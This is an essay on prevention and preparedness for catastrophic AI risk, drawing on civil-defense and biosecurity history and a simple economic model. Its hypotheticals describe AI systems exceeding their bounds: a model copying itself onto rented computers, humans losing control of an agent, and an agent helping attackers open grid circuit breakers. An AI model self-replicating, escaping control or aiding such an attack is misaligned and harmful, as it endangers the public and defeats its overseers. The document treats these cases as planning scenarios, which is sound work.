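# Preparedness and prevention in governing catastrophic AI risk

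## What prevention and preparedness mean

Prevention means lowering the chance that a catastrophe starts, while preparedness means building the capacity to limit the damage and recover, on the assumption that some catastrophes will start anyway. Governments developed both approaches for wars, floods and epidemics long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. Researchers and officials now use both terms for catastrophes that advanced AI might cause or help people cause, but they do not always define the terms the same way.

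The first example is an invented attack on a power grid. Emergency planners have rehearsed a similar one. Israel's annual national exercise in 2010 included a simulated cyberattack that shut down the country's biggest power station (Samimian-Darash, 2016, *Practicing Uncertainty*). Suppose that a small group with modest skills gets access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The group runs it as an agent, which means the model works through a long task on its own, using software tools and choosing each next step. The agent finds a flaw in the control software of a regional grid, writes code to exploit it and, on a January evening, opens the circuit breakers at a dozen substations.

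Prevention covers every step before the breakers open. The model's developer can test it for hacking skill before release, train it to refuse to help with attacks, check who its customers are, and guard its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) against theft. The grid company can find the flaw first and fix it, and the police can arrest the group.

A preparer assumes that the attack has succeeded and the city has lost power. Hospitals need generators and fuel to run them. Grid crews need to know how to run a substation by hand while the network is down, and in what order to restart the power stations. Someone in government needs to know in advance who has the authority to make the AI company cut off the agent. These measures do little to make the attack less likely, though they may deter it slightly, since a grid that can be restored within an hour is a less attractive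 target.

The balance shifts if the group uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot withdraw such a model, and whoever runs a private copy faces no customer checks and can retrain it not to refuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models and called for stronger critical infrastructure, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD.

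### The basic terms

A triggering event is the event that a given measure treats as the start of the harm. In this story, it is the opening of the breakers. Prevention is action that lowers the chance of the triggering event. Preparedness is action that people take in advance to limit the harm after it and to speed recovery. Training a crew months earlier is preparedness, but anything the crew improvises on the night is response.

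Preparedness mostly protects vital systems, the linked services that society depends on, such as power, water, finance, communications and health care. *Vital Systems Security* (Collier and Lakoff, 2015) dates the idea to the early twentieth century, when planners noticed how much daily life had come to depend on these systems. Hardening means making them less vulnerable before an attack or failure. Resilience is their capacity to absorb a shock, keep working and recover. Preparedness is something people do, and it partly produces the resilience of a grid or a hospital, though people sometimes use the two words interchangeably.

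Insurance differs from both prevention and preparedness. It pays for a loss from premiums that many people have already paid. The money can speed up rebuilding, but it doesn't prevent a blackout.

### Precaution, preemption and preparedness

Prevention comes in two forms that are worth keeping apart. The geographer Ben Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, separated them while studying how liberal democracies act on terrorism, epidemics and climate change. Precaution restrains a threat that someone has identified, even if the science is uncertain, before the damage becomes irreversible. Preemption acts against a threat before it has taken definite form. Anderson compared both with preparedness:

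| | Precaution | Preemption | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of intervention | After someone identifies a threat, before the damage is irreversible | Before a definite threat exists | While the effects of an event spread |
| Kind of uncertainty | A possible future that people can name | A potential event, improbable but with a high impact | A generic future, treated "as if" it were real |
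| Mode of action | Restrain or stop a process from outside it | Enter the conditions in which threats form, and change them | Build capabilities and resilience for use after the event |
| Examples | Moratoriums on new technologies | Preemptive war | Emergency planning |

In the grid case, precaution might be a regulator holding back a model that has proved good at breaking into industrial control systems, even though nobody can show that anyone will use it that way. For Anderson, the hard question about precaution is how much restraint is proportionate to the size and uncertainty of the threat. Preemption might be an intelligence service breaking into the networks where potential attackers recruit, before any of them has picked a target. Anderson's main example is the 2003 Iraq war, and he stresses that preemption produces new effects, including new threats. Preparedness requires much less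 knowledge of the attacker than precaution or preemption does, because a hospital generator works the same whether a hacker or an ice storm took out the line.

Anderson offers the comparison as a heuristic, and one government can follow all three logics at once. With AI, people also dispute where precaution ends and preemption begins, because that depends on whether a threat counts as identified. Someone who thinks the evidence already shows that AI systems could escape human control will see a pause in development as ordinary precaution, while someone who finds that danger speculative will see the pause as closer to preemption and harder to justify.

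### Where insurance gives out

The sociologist Andrew Lakoff (2007) argues in *Preparing for the Next Emergency* that preparedness becomes prominent where insurance reaches its limits, with events whose probability nobody can calculate but whose consequences could be catastrophic.

House fires, which insurance handles well, help show why it fails there. Suppose 100,000 households insure against fire, records show about 100 house fires a year among them, and a fire costs $200,000 on average. The insurer expects to pay out $20 million a year, so each household owes $200 plus the insurer's costs. The calculation works because there are records and because the fires are mostly independent of one another, so a bad year is not much worse than a good one. Lakoff makes the point about records in an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) after Hurricane Katrina: the older ways of protecting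 a population rely on rates that officials calculate for large numbers of people over long periods.

An AI-aided blackout fails both conditions. There is no record from which to calculate a yearly rate, and the loss falls on every policyholder in the region at once. A large enough blackout also disables the banks through which the insurer would pay. Failing the second condition causes problems even where records are good. Floods have long histories, yet the main insurer of homes against them in the United States is the federal government. *The Welfare Economics of Catastrophic Loss* (Jaffee and Russell, 2012) describes how private catastrophe insurance in the United States has steadily disappeared since the Second World War and been replaced by government programs.

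Lakoff's claim needs some qualification, though. Preparedness doesn't require an incalculable probability, since people prepare for hurricanes, whose frequency they know fairly well. And "incalculable" may be too strong even for rare events. Anderson describes a model from Risk Management Solutions, of a kind insurers use, that generates about 2,000 possible pandemics, varying factors such as the lethality of the virus and the place of the outbreak, and estimates losses across the whole set. But this model draws on virology and case studies of past epidemics, and modelers of AI catastrophes have far less to draw on. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. A model of AI catastrophes could still produce an estimate, but the estimate would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever built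 the model.

Preparedness avoids part of this problem. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that a government can ask useful questions about an event without knowing how likely it is. Their example is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented computers. A government can work out now who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to shut the model down. By contrast, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment requires a likelihood estimate, and leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or below an assessed likelihood of 1 in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues think this excludes exactly the kind of novel risk that advanced AI poses.

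Preparedness still depends partly on predicting what will happen and how likely it is. Preparations can fit the wrong event. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans, as Mengesha and colleagues note, did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. Stockpiling fuel is easy to defend without a probability, but an expensive or dangerous preparation needs at least a rough estimate of the chance and size of the loss. Lakoff's *Unprepared* reports that in 1999 American biodefense experts agreed unanimously that smallpox was the first biological threat to address, because the virus was virulent and the population vulnerable, though they thought an attack unlikely. A few years later the government set out to vaccinate up to ten million first responders. The vaccine can kill, and Collier and Lakoff's *The Problem of Securing Health*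 describes how the committee advising on the program could not weigh known side effects against an attack of unknown likelihood. The committee never reached a credible recommendation, many hospital staff declined to take part, and the program faltered.

### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers use bow-tie diagrams to show prevention and preparedness together. The knot in the middle is an unwanted event, which engineers call the top event and which corresponds to the triggering event. Causes fan out to the left and consequences to the right. Barriers on the left keep a cause from producing the event, and barriers on the right keep the event from growing into a disaster. In an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Recovery controls*, a driver loses control of a car on a busy motorway. Anti-lock brakes and an airbag belong on the right, since the brakes keep the skid from involving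 other cars and the airbag makes a crash less deadly. A sober driver would be a barrier on the left because sobriety makes losing control less likely.

The diagram joins two older methods. The left half is a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The grid attack needs both a flaw in the software and a way into the control network, so closing off either one is enough to prevent it. The right half is an event tree, which works forward and branches according to whether each safeguard holds. Bow-ties spread through oil and gas, mining and aviation between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2022), guidance from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

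Several researchers have proposed the method for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) puts "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" at the knot. The left side has limits on computing power, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The right side has internationally coordinated shutdown protocols and a response plan written beforehand. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests two other knots: a model copying itself during or just after training, and users getting around the limits on a model already on sale.

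The method doesn't specify which event goes in the middle. ICAO's guidance says that there is no agreed definition of a good top event and that "any event can be taken". This matters a great deal for AI, because choosing a different event changes what counts as prevention.

Whether a measure counts as prevention or preparedness depends on which event is treated as the triggering event. If the event is a break-in at a bank, patching the bank's software is prevention. If it is the spread of a model that is very good at finding software flaws, after someone steals or publishes its weights, the same patch is preparedness, because it doesn't stop the spread but limits what people can do with the model afterwards. If it is a nationwide stop in payments, even the bank's offline backups are prevention, because a bank that can restore its accounts overnight is less likely to bring down others. Two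 people who disagree about whether AI policy neglects preparedness may therefore be classifying the same patch differently.

Published examples show how easily prevention and preparedness are confused. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines the event as an AI giving out information on how to make a bioweapon, and lists customer checks and censoring the model's output as reactive barriers, to the right of the knot. But an output filter that works stops the information from reaching anyone, so for the event as worded it seems to belong on the left. If the event were the release of a pathogen, both measures would clearly be prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) goes further and uses "emergency preparedness" for measures that make AI catastrophes less likely, which is prevention as defined above. This usage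 follows China's Emergency Response Law, which treats "prevention and preparedness" as a single phase, the first of four.

According to ICAO's guidance, bow-ties treat causation as a straight line, focus on one event at a time and carry a significant risk of oversimplifying highly automated systems. The guidance also warns that different users may get different results. AI adds a further difficulty because, unlike ice on a motorway, a human attacker will study the barriers to find a way around them, and a capable AI agent might too.

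### Which catastrophes

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes catastrophic events as having devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and calls a catastrophe existential if humanity could never recover from it. It sorts the risks by cause: malicious use, competitive races, failures inside organizations, and rogue AIs. Sorting them by what the event itself would look like is more useful for comparing prevention with preparedness, and gives four main kinds.

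The first is misuse, in which people use AI for a cyberattack like the one on the grid, or to make and release a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and regaining it is hard or impossible. The third is cascading failure. If hospitals, payment networks and freight companies all depend on the same few AI systems, one fault can stop them together, even if nobody attacks the systems and they remain under human control. The last is a gradual loss of human influence, as people and institutions hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back.

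Gradual loss fits the bow-tie badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes it from the other routes to disaster because it need not involve a discrete catastrophe. Without one, the bow-tie has no obvious knot, and even a prepared government would not know when to begin its response. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar problem with the concentration of power, a related class of risk. Although they had favored scenarios with clear triggers, they identified no emergency capability as indispensable in one of the power scenarios. They concluded that either their list of capabilities had a gap or the problem was not one for emergency response.

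## How preparedness grew from civil defense to biosecurity

Most of the techniques that governments use to prepare for emergencies were first developed for war, some of them for choosing what to bomb. Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff have written the main history of how American officials adapted these techniques to defense, and later to hurricanes, terrorism and epidemics. They started from the homeland security and pandemic plans of the early 2000s and worked backward through the archives of forgotten federal agencies, according to USC Dornsife's *'Historically inclined' anthropologists trace the evolution of US emergency risk assessment*, a profile of the research behind their book *The Government of Emergency* (2021). This method is good at finding the origins of present practice, but it can exaggerate the importance of earlier programs such as American civil defense, which produced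 far more plans than shelters.

### The vital points of an economy

In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army taught its air officers, asked how bombers could cripple an industrial country without destroying all of it. Bombing theorists compared the enemy's war economy to a body with arteries. Many factories may depend on the same few power stations, rail junctions and refineries, so an air force that destroys those can stop the factories without hitting them. In *Vulnerability of Vital Systems*, Collier and Lakoff describe this as a search for an enemy's "vital targets".

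German factories kept producing weapons through massive air raids in the Second World War, which showed that an economy could survive more bombing than the theory suggested. Afterward, the US Air Force wanted to know why. In *Succeeding through Failure*, Lakoff tells his interviewer, the anthropologist Joanne Randa Nucho, that German industry had spare capacity and could replace critical supplies with substitutes. This meant that attackers had to look harder for things nobody could replace, and defenders had to keep spare capacity and substitutes ready. Lakoff traces the present idea of resilience, in power grids and in climate policy, back to this analysis, though ecologists and engineers have their own histories of the word.

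American officials already knew a good deal about their own economy because they had run it during two wars. The War Production Board in the Second World War and the Office of Defense Mobilization in the Korean War had to keep shortages from delaying weapons production. Warships need steel, steel mills need coal and electricity, and power stations need steel, so officials had to plan for them together. They used matrix algebra and linear programming, a method for dividing scarce resources among competing uses, to work out what the whole chain required.

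Once the Soviet Union had long-range bombers and an atomic bomb, American planners assumed that Soviet commanders would choose targets much as American bombing theorists had, and would aim at the cities and industries the United States needed to fight. The planners could then list the likely targets themselves and start protecting them.

### How planners prepared a city

Under the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, states and cities carried the main responsibility for protecting people from attack. The new Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) could advise, guide and assist them but not command them. In *Distributed preparedness*, Collier and Lakoff (2008) use the title phrase for the arrangement that followed. Planners mapped the country as a field of potential targets, then divided the work among existing state and local governments.

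Local planners generally began by looking on a map for their city's most likely target. A 1951 FCDA manual advised them to survey the city's industries and services and consider how important each was to national defense. They then divided the area around the assumed target center into zones, with inner, middle and outer bands, and used roads as boundaries so that crews could move between zones.

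The planner next estimated the damage. The FCDA published the size of the damage zones for bombs of different power, so a planner could lay them over the map, count the people, houses and water mains inside each, and compare what the city would need with what it had. Suppose 20,000 people in the zones would need a hospital bed, and the city had 3,000 beds outside the damaged area. The planner might assign the shortfall of 17,000 beds to the surrounding counties, which would have to find school gymnasiums, cots and nurses and agree in advance to send ambulances.

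This arrangement was weak because it depended on all those local bodies agreeing. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history of civil defense written under contract for the federal government, reports an example that the FCDA's head, Val Peterson, gave to a Senate subcommittee in 1955. The blast and fire from one very large bomb over Philadelphia would involve three states, 11 counties and 39 municipalities with more than 10,000 people each. Peterson said that any state or county that refused to cooperate could endanger everyone in the metropolitan area.

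The public saw little of this. They saw Bert the Turtle, a cartoon character who taught schoolchildren to "duck and cover", and later campaigns that told people where the fallout shelters were. The research organization CNA (2026) describes both in its short history of the field.

### What the hydrogen bomb changed

Early civil defense planners assumed bombs about as powerful as those that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which each had the force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. A 10-megaton hydrogen bomb has about 500 times that force. When it explodes at ground level, it also throws up huge amounts of earth that come down as radioactive fallout wherever the wind takes them, a danger the early planners had hardly considered. An American test in the Pacific in 1954 contaminated about 7,000 square miles.

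In the first half of 1956, a House subcommittee led by Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, held hearings on what this meant for civil defense. Walmer Strope, an analyst at a Navy laboratory in San Francisco that studied defense against radiation, testified that a megaton bomb exploding on the ground in Washington would quite likely kill everybody in Philadelphia (House Committee on Government Operations, *Civil Defense for National Survival*, 1956). A map with circles around the target was therefore a poor guide to who was in danger.

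Strope's larger complaint was that planners assumed away the difficult parts. He argued that a good plan should not depend on seven things: the power of the bomb, the kind of explosion, the number of bombs, the place, the time, the amount of warning, and the existence of a central authority to give orders. He called these dependencies the "seven deadly sins of atomic defense planning," and the FCDA's 1951 manual committed most of them. Its bands around a center made sense only for one bomb of moderate size, bursting high above the place where the planners expected it. Strope compared such plans to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications built for one kind of German attack that failed against another.

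On central authority, Strope warned of plans that start only when a particular person telephones, since that person may be gone and the lines may be down. As an example, Holifield said he understood that southern California's civil defense directors had all been away at a convention during a West Coast alert the year before.

In the alternative, which Strope called target-oriented planning, planners start with whatever needs protecting and work out what it depends on. In his example, a naval shipyard's drydocks can withstand a blast of 50 pounds per square inch but need electricity from a plant that collapses at 5. Until someone protects the power supply or provides another one, money spent on stronger pumps and cranes is wasted. When Strope's laboratory did this kind of analysis, it usually found that the weakest link was the workers, who had no protection from fallout. Shelters also had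 to keep people fit for recovery work, because those who survived in a poor shelter but received a high dose of radiation could not safely go out and clear the contamination.

The Navy had adopted a plan from the same laboratory for rescue and firefighting after an attack. Every base with at least 2,500 people became a "cell" with its own trained crew. An attack would destroy some cells and pin down others, and the rest would start work from the edge of the damage, wherever that was.

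Strope also argued that shelters were worth building even at the point where an enemy aimed. Imagine an intercontinental missile, he said, aimed at the building in Los Angeles where the hearing was taking place, and accurate enough that half of all such missiles would land within 5 miles. He put the chance that the building would end up too close to the explosion for any shelter to help at 4 in 100. The arithmetic is easy to check. If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped way, the chance of a hit within R miles is

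1 − 2^(−(R/5)²)

which comes to 4% when R is 1.2 miles. But Strope also said that very good shelters would protect people to within 1 or 2 miles of a 10-megaton explosion, and at 2 miles the chance is more than 10%. The figure is also for one missile. With ten missiles, each with an independent 4% chance, the chance of at least one landing too close is 1 − 0.96^10, or about a third. So the estimate depends on the number of weapons, one of Strope's own seven sins. The argument for shelters still holds up fairly well, because without them a 10-megaton bomb would kill or injure most people within about 700 square miles through blast, heat and immediate radiation alone. Strope thought that good shelters could reduce this to between 3 and 12 square miles.

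Other witnesses worried more about what would come after an attack. In Limn's *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival*, Collier and Lakoff argue that the hydrogen bomb shifted the main problem from rescuing a damaged city to keeping a country going. Arthur Flemming, the head of the Office of Defense Mobilization, said his staff had put data on computer tape covering about 20,000 factories, the 400 largest power stations, and the population of 25,000 places. With a Univac, an early commercial computer, they could calculate the damage and casualties from a hypothetical attack. They could not yet calculate what the country could still produce, because a surviving factory might depend on a supplier that had been destroyed.

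Over the next few years several groups tried to fill that gap. In 1960 the Stanford Research Institute studied the country's oil pipelines as one network of pipes, pumps and tanks, to learn how losing some parts would affect the whole network and the electricity supply. The National Planning Association built a computer model called PARM, which represented the economy as thousands of linked activities. This work applied Strope's weak-link analysis to a nation, and it is the clearest origin of what Collier and Lakoff call vital systems security.

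Most of the shelters were never built. Holifield's subcommittee asked for a national shelter system and a permanent department of civil defense. The FCDA replied that the only two ways to protect people were to move them or shield them, and that without careful study the government could waste billions on shelters of the wrong kind or in the wrong place. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully fired an intercontinental missile, which weakened the case for moving people because such a missile would arrive before a city could be evacuated. That autumn a panel under H. Rowan Gaither told President Eisenhower that it knew of no defense likely to save more lives for the same money than fallout shelters. The panel proposed spending about $25 billion over five years to protect the population, including through air and missile defenses, while the FCDA's entire budget for 1958 was $39.3 million.

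At a meeting of the National Security Council, the FCDA's new head, Leo Hoegh, said that the shelters might save 50 million lives. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, answered that they might frighten America's allies into thinking that the United States was preparing for war. Eisenhower rejected the shelter program. Yoshpe, writing more than twenty years later, concluded that the United States still had only a marginal civil defense program, and he blamed this mainly on the indifference of presidents and Congress. But he clearly wanted a stronger program, and a skeptic could read the same record as evidence that politicians repeatedly doubted anyone could prepare for a nuclear war at a bearable price.

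### One plan for every hazard

While civil defense planners prepared for nuclear attack, other officials dealt with peacetime emergencies. Federal work on floods and fires began in the 1930s with levees, forest management and relief money, and it grew in the 1960s and early 1970s after several large natural disasters. In the 1970s emergency managers also took on toxic spills and nuclear accidents. They borrowed scenarios and simulations from civil defense, but often argued with its planners over whether towns should spend their time preparing for a nuclear attack or for floods.

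In his SSRC essay on Hurricane Katrina, Lakoff contrasts the command hierarchy of civil defense with the looser, more local organization of emergency management. He and Collier later described civil defense as deliberately distributed, which fits poorly with that contrast. The 1950 act and Peterson's complaints about his lack of authority suggest that the later account is more accurate, at least for work inside American cities.

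In 1979 President Jimmy Carter's administration joined the two fields in the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA adopted all-hazards planning, which focuses more on the capabilities that different disasters call for than on the particular threat. After an earthquake, a chemical accident or a bombing, somebody has to warn people, coordinate the agencies, tell the public what to do and organize the recovery. A county that can shelter 5,000 people after a flood can shelter most of them after an attack. The idea resembles Strope's test that a good plan should not depend on the kind of bomb, but extends it to disasters that involve no bomb.

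All-hazards planning did not end the argument over which hazards came first. Lakoff notes that Democratic presidents tended to stress FEMA's work on natural disasters and Republican presidents its work on civil defense. Even with all-hazards planning, FEMA responded so badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 that some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. Democracy Journal's *The Gathering Storm* credits James Lee Witt, who took over in 1993 and reorganized the agency around all hazards, with its much better response to the Northridge earthquake in 1994. But Witt had already run emergency response in Arkansas, and at FEMA he also cut layers of management and got rid of political appointees. His experience and a good staff might have produced the same improvement under another doctrine, so Northridge is weak evidence for all-hazards planning in particular.

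After the attacks of September 11, 2001, preparedness focused mainly on terrorism. FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose officials still spoke of preparing for all hazards. They chose 15 disaster scenarios, including an anthrax attack, an influenza pandemic, a nuclear explosion, a major earthquake and a major hurricane, and used them to list the tasks that different agencies would have to perform. In July 2005 the department's secretary, Michael Chertoff, presented the national preparedness plan and insisted that the department dealt with natural disasters as well as terrorists. Less than seven weeks later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

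People disagreed about what had gone wrong during Katrina. SSRC's *The Red Pill* argues that the changes after September 11 had weakened the country's defenses against both natural disasters and terrorism. Lakoff observed that officials blamed a failure to carry out all-hazards planning and did not question the approach itself, and he expected the reforms to be mostly technical. He was largely right. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA more independence inside the department and more responsibility for preparedness, but kept the basic approach.

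In March 2011, President Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 8 replaced a 2003 directive on national preparedness. It ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set a national preparedness goal and build a system for reaching it, with duties for businesses, charities and individual citizens, and for every level of government. It also broadened the term "national preparedness" to cover prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Prevention here mainly means stopping terrorist attacks. So in official American usage, as in China's Emergency Response Law, preventing an event can count as part of preparing for it.

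CNA's history shows that officials repeatedly shifted their focus to the latest disaster, which all-hazards planning was supposed to prevent. They concentrated on terrorism after 2001, on regional plans for large natural disasters after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, and on public health after the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009.

### Disease becomes an emergency

For most of the twentieth century, American officials dealt with infectious disease mainly by preventing it. They cleaned up water, vaccinated children and tracked illness rates over many years. The swine flu campaign of 1976 took prevention furthest by trying to vaccinate the entire population.

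In January 1976 David Lewis, an Army private at Fort Dix in New Jersey, had influenza and was under orders to stay in quarters, but he joined a 50-mile hike through the snow, according to Salon's *The last great swine flu epidemic* (2009). He died soon afterward. Doctors found 13 cases at the base, and some experts thought the virus was closely related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. The health secretary, David Mathews, passed on a projection that it would kill a million in 1976. Barely a month after Lewis's death, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population, and on October 14 he received the vaccine in front of television cameras, according to Time's *Between Panic and Apathy*.

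Officials suspended the program in December, about ten weeks after it began, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. By then more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, and the expected pandemic had not come. The epidemiologist Philip Alcabes told Kate Fillion in *Maclean's Interview* that the campaign was a "public health fiasco" and that federal officials had jumped far ahead of the facts.

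That judgment owes something to hindsight. The fact that no pandemic came does not prove that it was foolish to fear one in March. A better criticism is that officials committed themselves to vaccinating everyone in advance, which meant accepting the side effects whether or not there was a pandemic. Some advisers had raised the option of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the plan's supporters objected that influenza moves faster than any vaccination program could. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that when scientific data are very limited, officials should decide in advance when they will formally reconsider a program. Officials had looked at the question again during the summer of 1976, but without any such procedure.

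In the 1990s, fear of biological weapons brought national security officials into public health. Defectors described a huge Soviet weapons program, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, turned out to have tried to make biological weapons too. A government can detect an outbreak and treat people quickly, even though it can't vaccinate a whole country against every germ an attacker might choose. Congress therefore began paying to train emergency crews in large cities in 1996, and in 1999 the federal government began to stockpile medicines that it could fly to the scene of an attack. Exercises such as Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox attack in 2001, raised the same concern among senior officials, and later that year someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators.

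Lakoff (2008), in *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared*, argues that over about three decades officials came to see infectious disease as a problem of preparedness at least as much as of prevention, and that they took many of their methods from the military and from civil defense. He calls what they planned for the "generic biothreat". A terrorist's smallpox, a new influenza from a poultry farm and an undescribed germ are biologically very different, but they look much the same to an emergency planner because each calls for laboratories that can detect it, hospitals with room for a rush of patients, and a way to get medicine and instructions to the public. All-hazards planning had treated floods and bombs in the same way.

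The idea works better for some preparations than for others. Hospital beds and laboratories help in almost any outbreak, but smallpox vaccine is useless against influenza. Choosing a vaccine still meant choosing a particular threat, as biodefense experts did in 1999 when they put smallpox first.

By 2005 a dangerous strain of bird flu was spreading among poultry in Asia and had killed about half of the relatively few people known to have caught it. In November of that year President George W. Bush published a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. In 1976 a similar fear had led the government to try to vaccinate the whole population ahead of a pandemic. This time it spent money on watching for outbreaks abroad, on stockpiles of antiviral drugs and some vaccine, on factories that could make new vaccine faster, and on state and local plans. Part of this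 was still prevention, because officials hoped to contain an outbreak where it started, but most of the money bought the ability to act later, when they would know more about the virus.

Cold War ideas about vital systems also carried over into biosecurity. Lakoff points out that "flattening the curve", the slogan of early 2020, meant spreading COVID-19 cases over time so that hospitals could keep working, not reducing the total number of cases. Officials similarly decided who was an "essential worker" by asking which industries the country could not do without.

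### Ordinary government or permanent emergency

Collier and Lakoff find this history fairly reassuring. In their account, American reformers of the 1920s and 1930s wanted a president who could act quickly in a war or a depression without becoming a despot. They placed emergency planning within the normal government, in small offices that had few forces of their own and mainly coordinated other agencies. FEMA descends from those offices. Lakoff calls the arrangement precarious because it depends on competent leaders and good relations between many jurisdictions, but he regards it as a way to handle emergencies under the constitution.

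Other writers are more critical. The philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in *State of Exception* that modern governments suspend ordinary law for emergencies so often that ruling by exception has become normal. *Preempting Emergence* (Cooper, 2006) raises a related worry about biodefense. If the enemy is an unspecified microbe that could emerge anywhere, then public health, medical research and war all become parts of one security program, and it is hard to say when that program would be finished. *Prepper Pedagogy*, published in the geography journal *Antipode*, focuses more on citizens, arguing that preparedness trains them to be resilient while classing some kinds of people as threats.

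Both sides can find support in the record of 1956. Holifield's subcommittee wanted the head of civil defense to have legal powers to act in peacetime, before any declaration of emergency, which is close to what the critics fear. But elected politicians made the proposal in public hearings, and the FCDA complained that the wording left it unclear whether the new powers would include drafting people or requisitioning property. When Congress finally amended the law in 1958, it made civil defense a joint responsibility of the federal government and the states, which looks much more like ordinary government than a suspension of it. The government's secrecy is harder to reconcile with the reassuring view. The physicist Ralph Lapp testified that the government had waited almost a year before telling Americans about fallout, and a planner in Los Angeles complained that nearby military bases expected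 his city's help under plans he was not allowed to see. Cooper's argument also covers biodefense after 2001, and that part can't be settled with evidence from the 1950s.

A third view is that much of preparedness is a performance. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some disaster plans "fantasy documents", which reassure the public that experts have a danger under control when nobody knows how to control it. Civil defense is good evidence for this view. By 1956 the FCDA officially assumed in its planning that lethal fallout would spread far beyond the blast area. But when the subcommittee's staff asked Strope whether he knew of any operational plan that accounted for this, he said he didn't.

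Yet some of the performance was deliberate and meant for Soviet leaders. Herman Kahn, the best-known nuclear strategist of the period, argued that the threat of retaliation would deter the Soviet Union only if its leaders believed that the United States was ready to fight a nuclear war and rebuild afterward. By that reasoning, even a mediocre shelter program might have helped deter an attack if Soviet leaders took it more seriously than Congress did.

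## How the value of each depends on the chance and size of the loss

The Gaither panel, which recommended fallout shelters in 1957, compared defenses by the lives they would save for the same money. Economists later developed a more general way to make such comparisons. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two ways to deal with a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection lowers the chance of the loss, and self-insurance lowers its size. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, counts a company's firewalls and training against fraudulent emails as self-protection against hackers, and its backups and disaster recovery as self-insurance.

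Self-protection is the same as prevention, and self-insurance covers most of preparedness. As with the bow-tie diagram, the label depends on which event counts as the loss. Economists' terms can also be confusing, because *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) uses "prevention" for both self-protection and self-insurance.

### The best split

The simplest version of the model has a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about average cost and so regards a certain loss of 1 as exactly as bad as a 1% chance of losing 100. The planner spends x on prevention and y on preparedness. The chance of the loss is p(x), which falls as x rises. The size of the loss, if it happens, is L(y), which falls as y rises. The planner chooses x and y to minimize

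p(x)L(y) + x + y

The first term is the expected loss, the chance multiplied by the size. The other two are the bills for prevention and preparedness.

Write p′(x) for the change in the chance when the planner spends one more unit on prevention, and L′(y) for the change in the loss from one more unit of preparedness. Both are negative. If it pays to do some of each, the planner should keep spending on each until the last unit saves exactly one unit of expected loss:

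−p′(x)L(y) = 1

−p(x)L′(y) = 1

In the first condition, the saving from prevention is the drop in the chance multiplied by the loss that would have followed. In the second, the saving from preparedness is the drop in the loss multiplied by the chance that the loss happens. So the more a planner has done of one, the smaller the return on the other. A city that can restore its power in an hour gains less from stopping an attack on the grid, and generators are less useful to a city that attackers almost never get into. One more unit of either lowers the return on the other by p′(x)L′(y), which is positive because both factors are negative.

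Combining the two conditions gives a handy rule:

−p′(x)/p(x) = −L′(y)/L(y)

At the best split, the last dollar spent on prevention cuts the chance by the same percentage as the last dollar spent on preparedness cuts the loss. This rule assumes that each further cut of the same percentage is more expensive than the one before. If every halving of the chance cost the same, and so did every halving of the loss, the planner should buy only the cheaper kind of halving. If halvings got cheaper as spending grew, as they might for a program with large setup costs, a split that looks even could be the worst one.

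### A worked example

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 4% and the average loss if it happens is 100 units, so the expected loss is 4 units a year. Halving either the chance or the loss reduces this to 2, and halving both reduces it to 1. The first halving therefore saves 2 units a year and the second saves only 1, regardless of the order.

The best split also depends on how much each reduction costs. Let p(x) = 0.04/(1 + x) and L(y) = 100/(1 + y), so that the first unit of spending halves either term and halving it again takes two more. Spending 1 unit on prevention alone gives a total cost, counting both spending and expected loss, of 3, as does spending 1 unit on each. Under the two conditions above, the best split is about 0.59 units on each, for a total of about 2.76.

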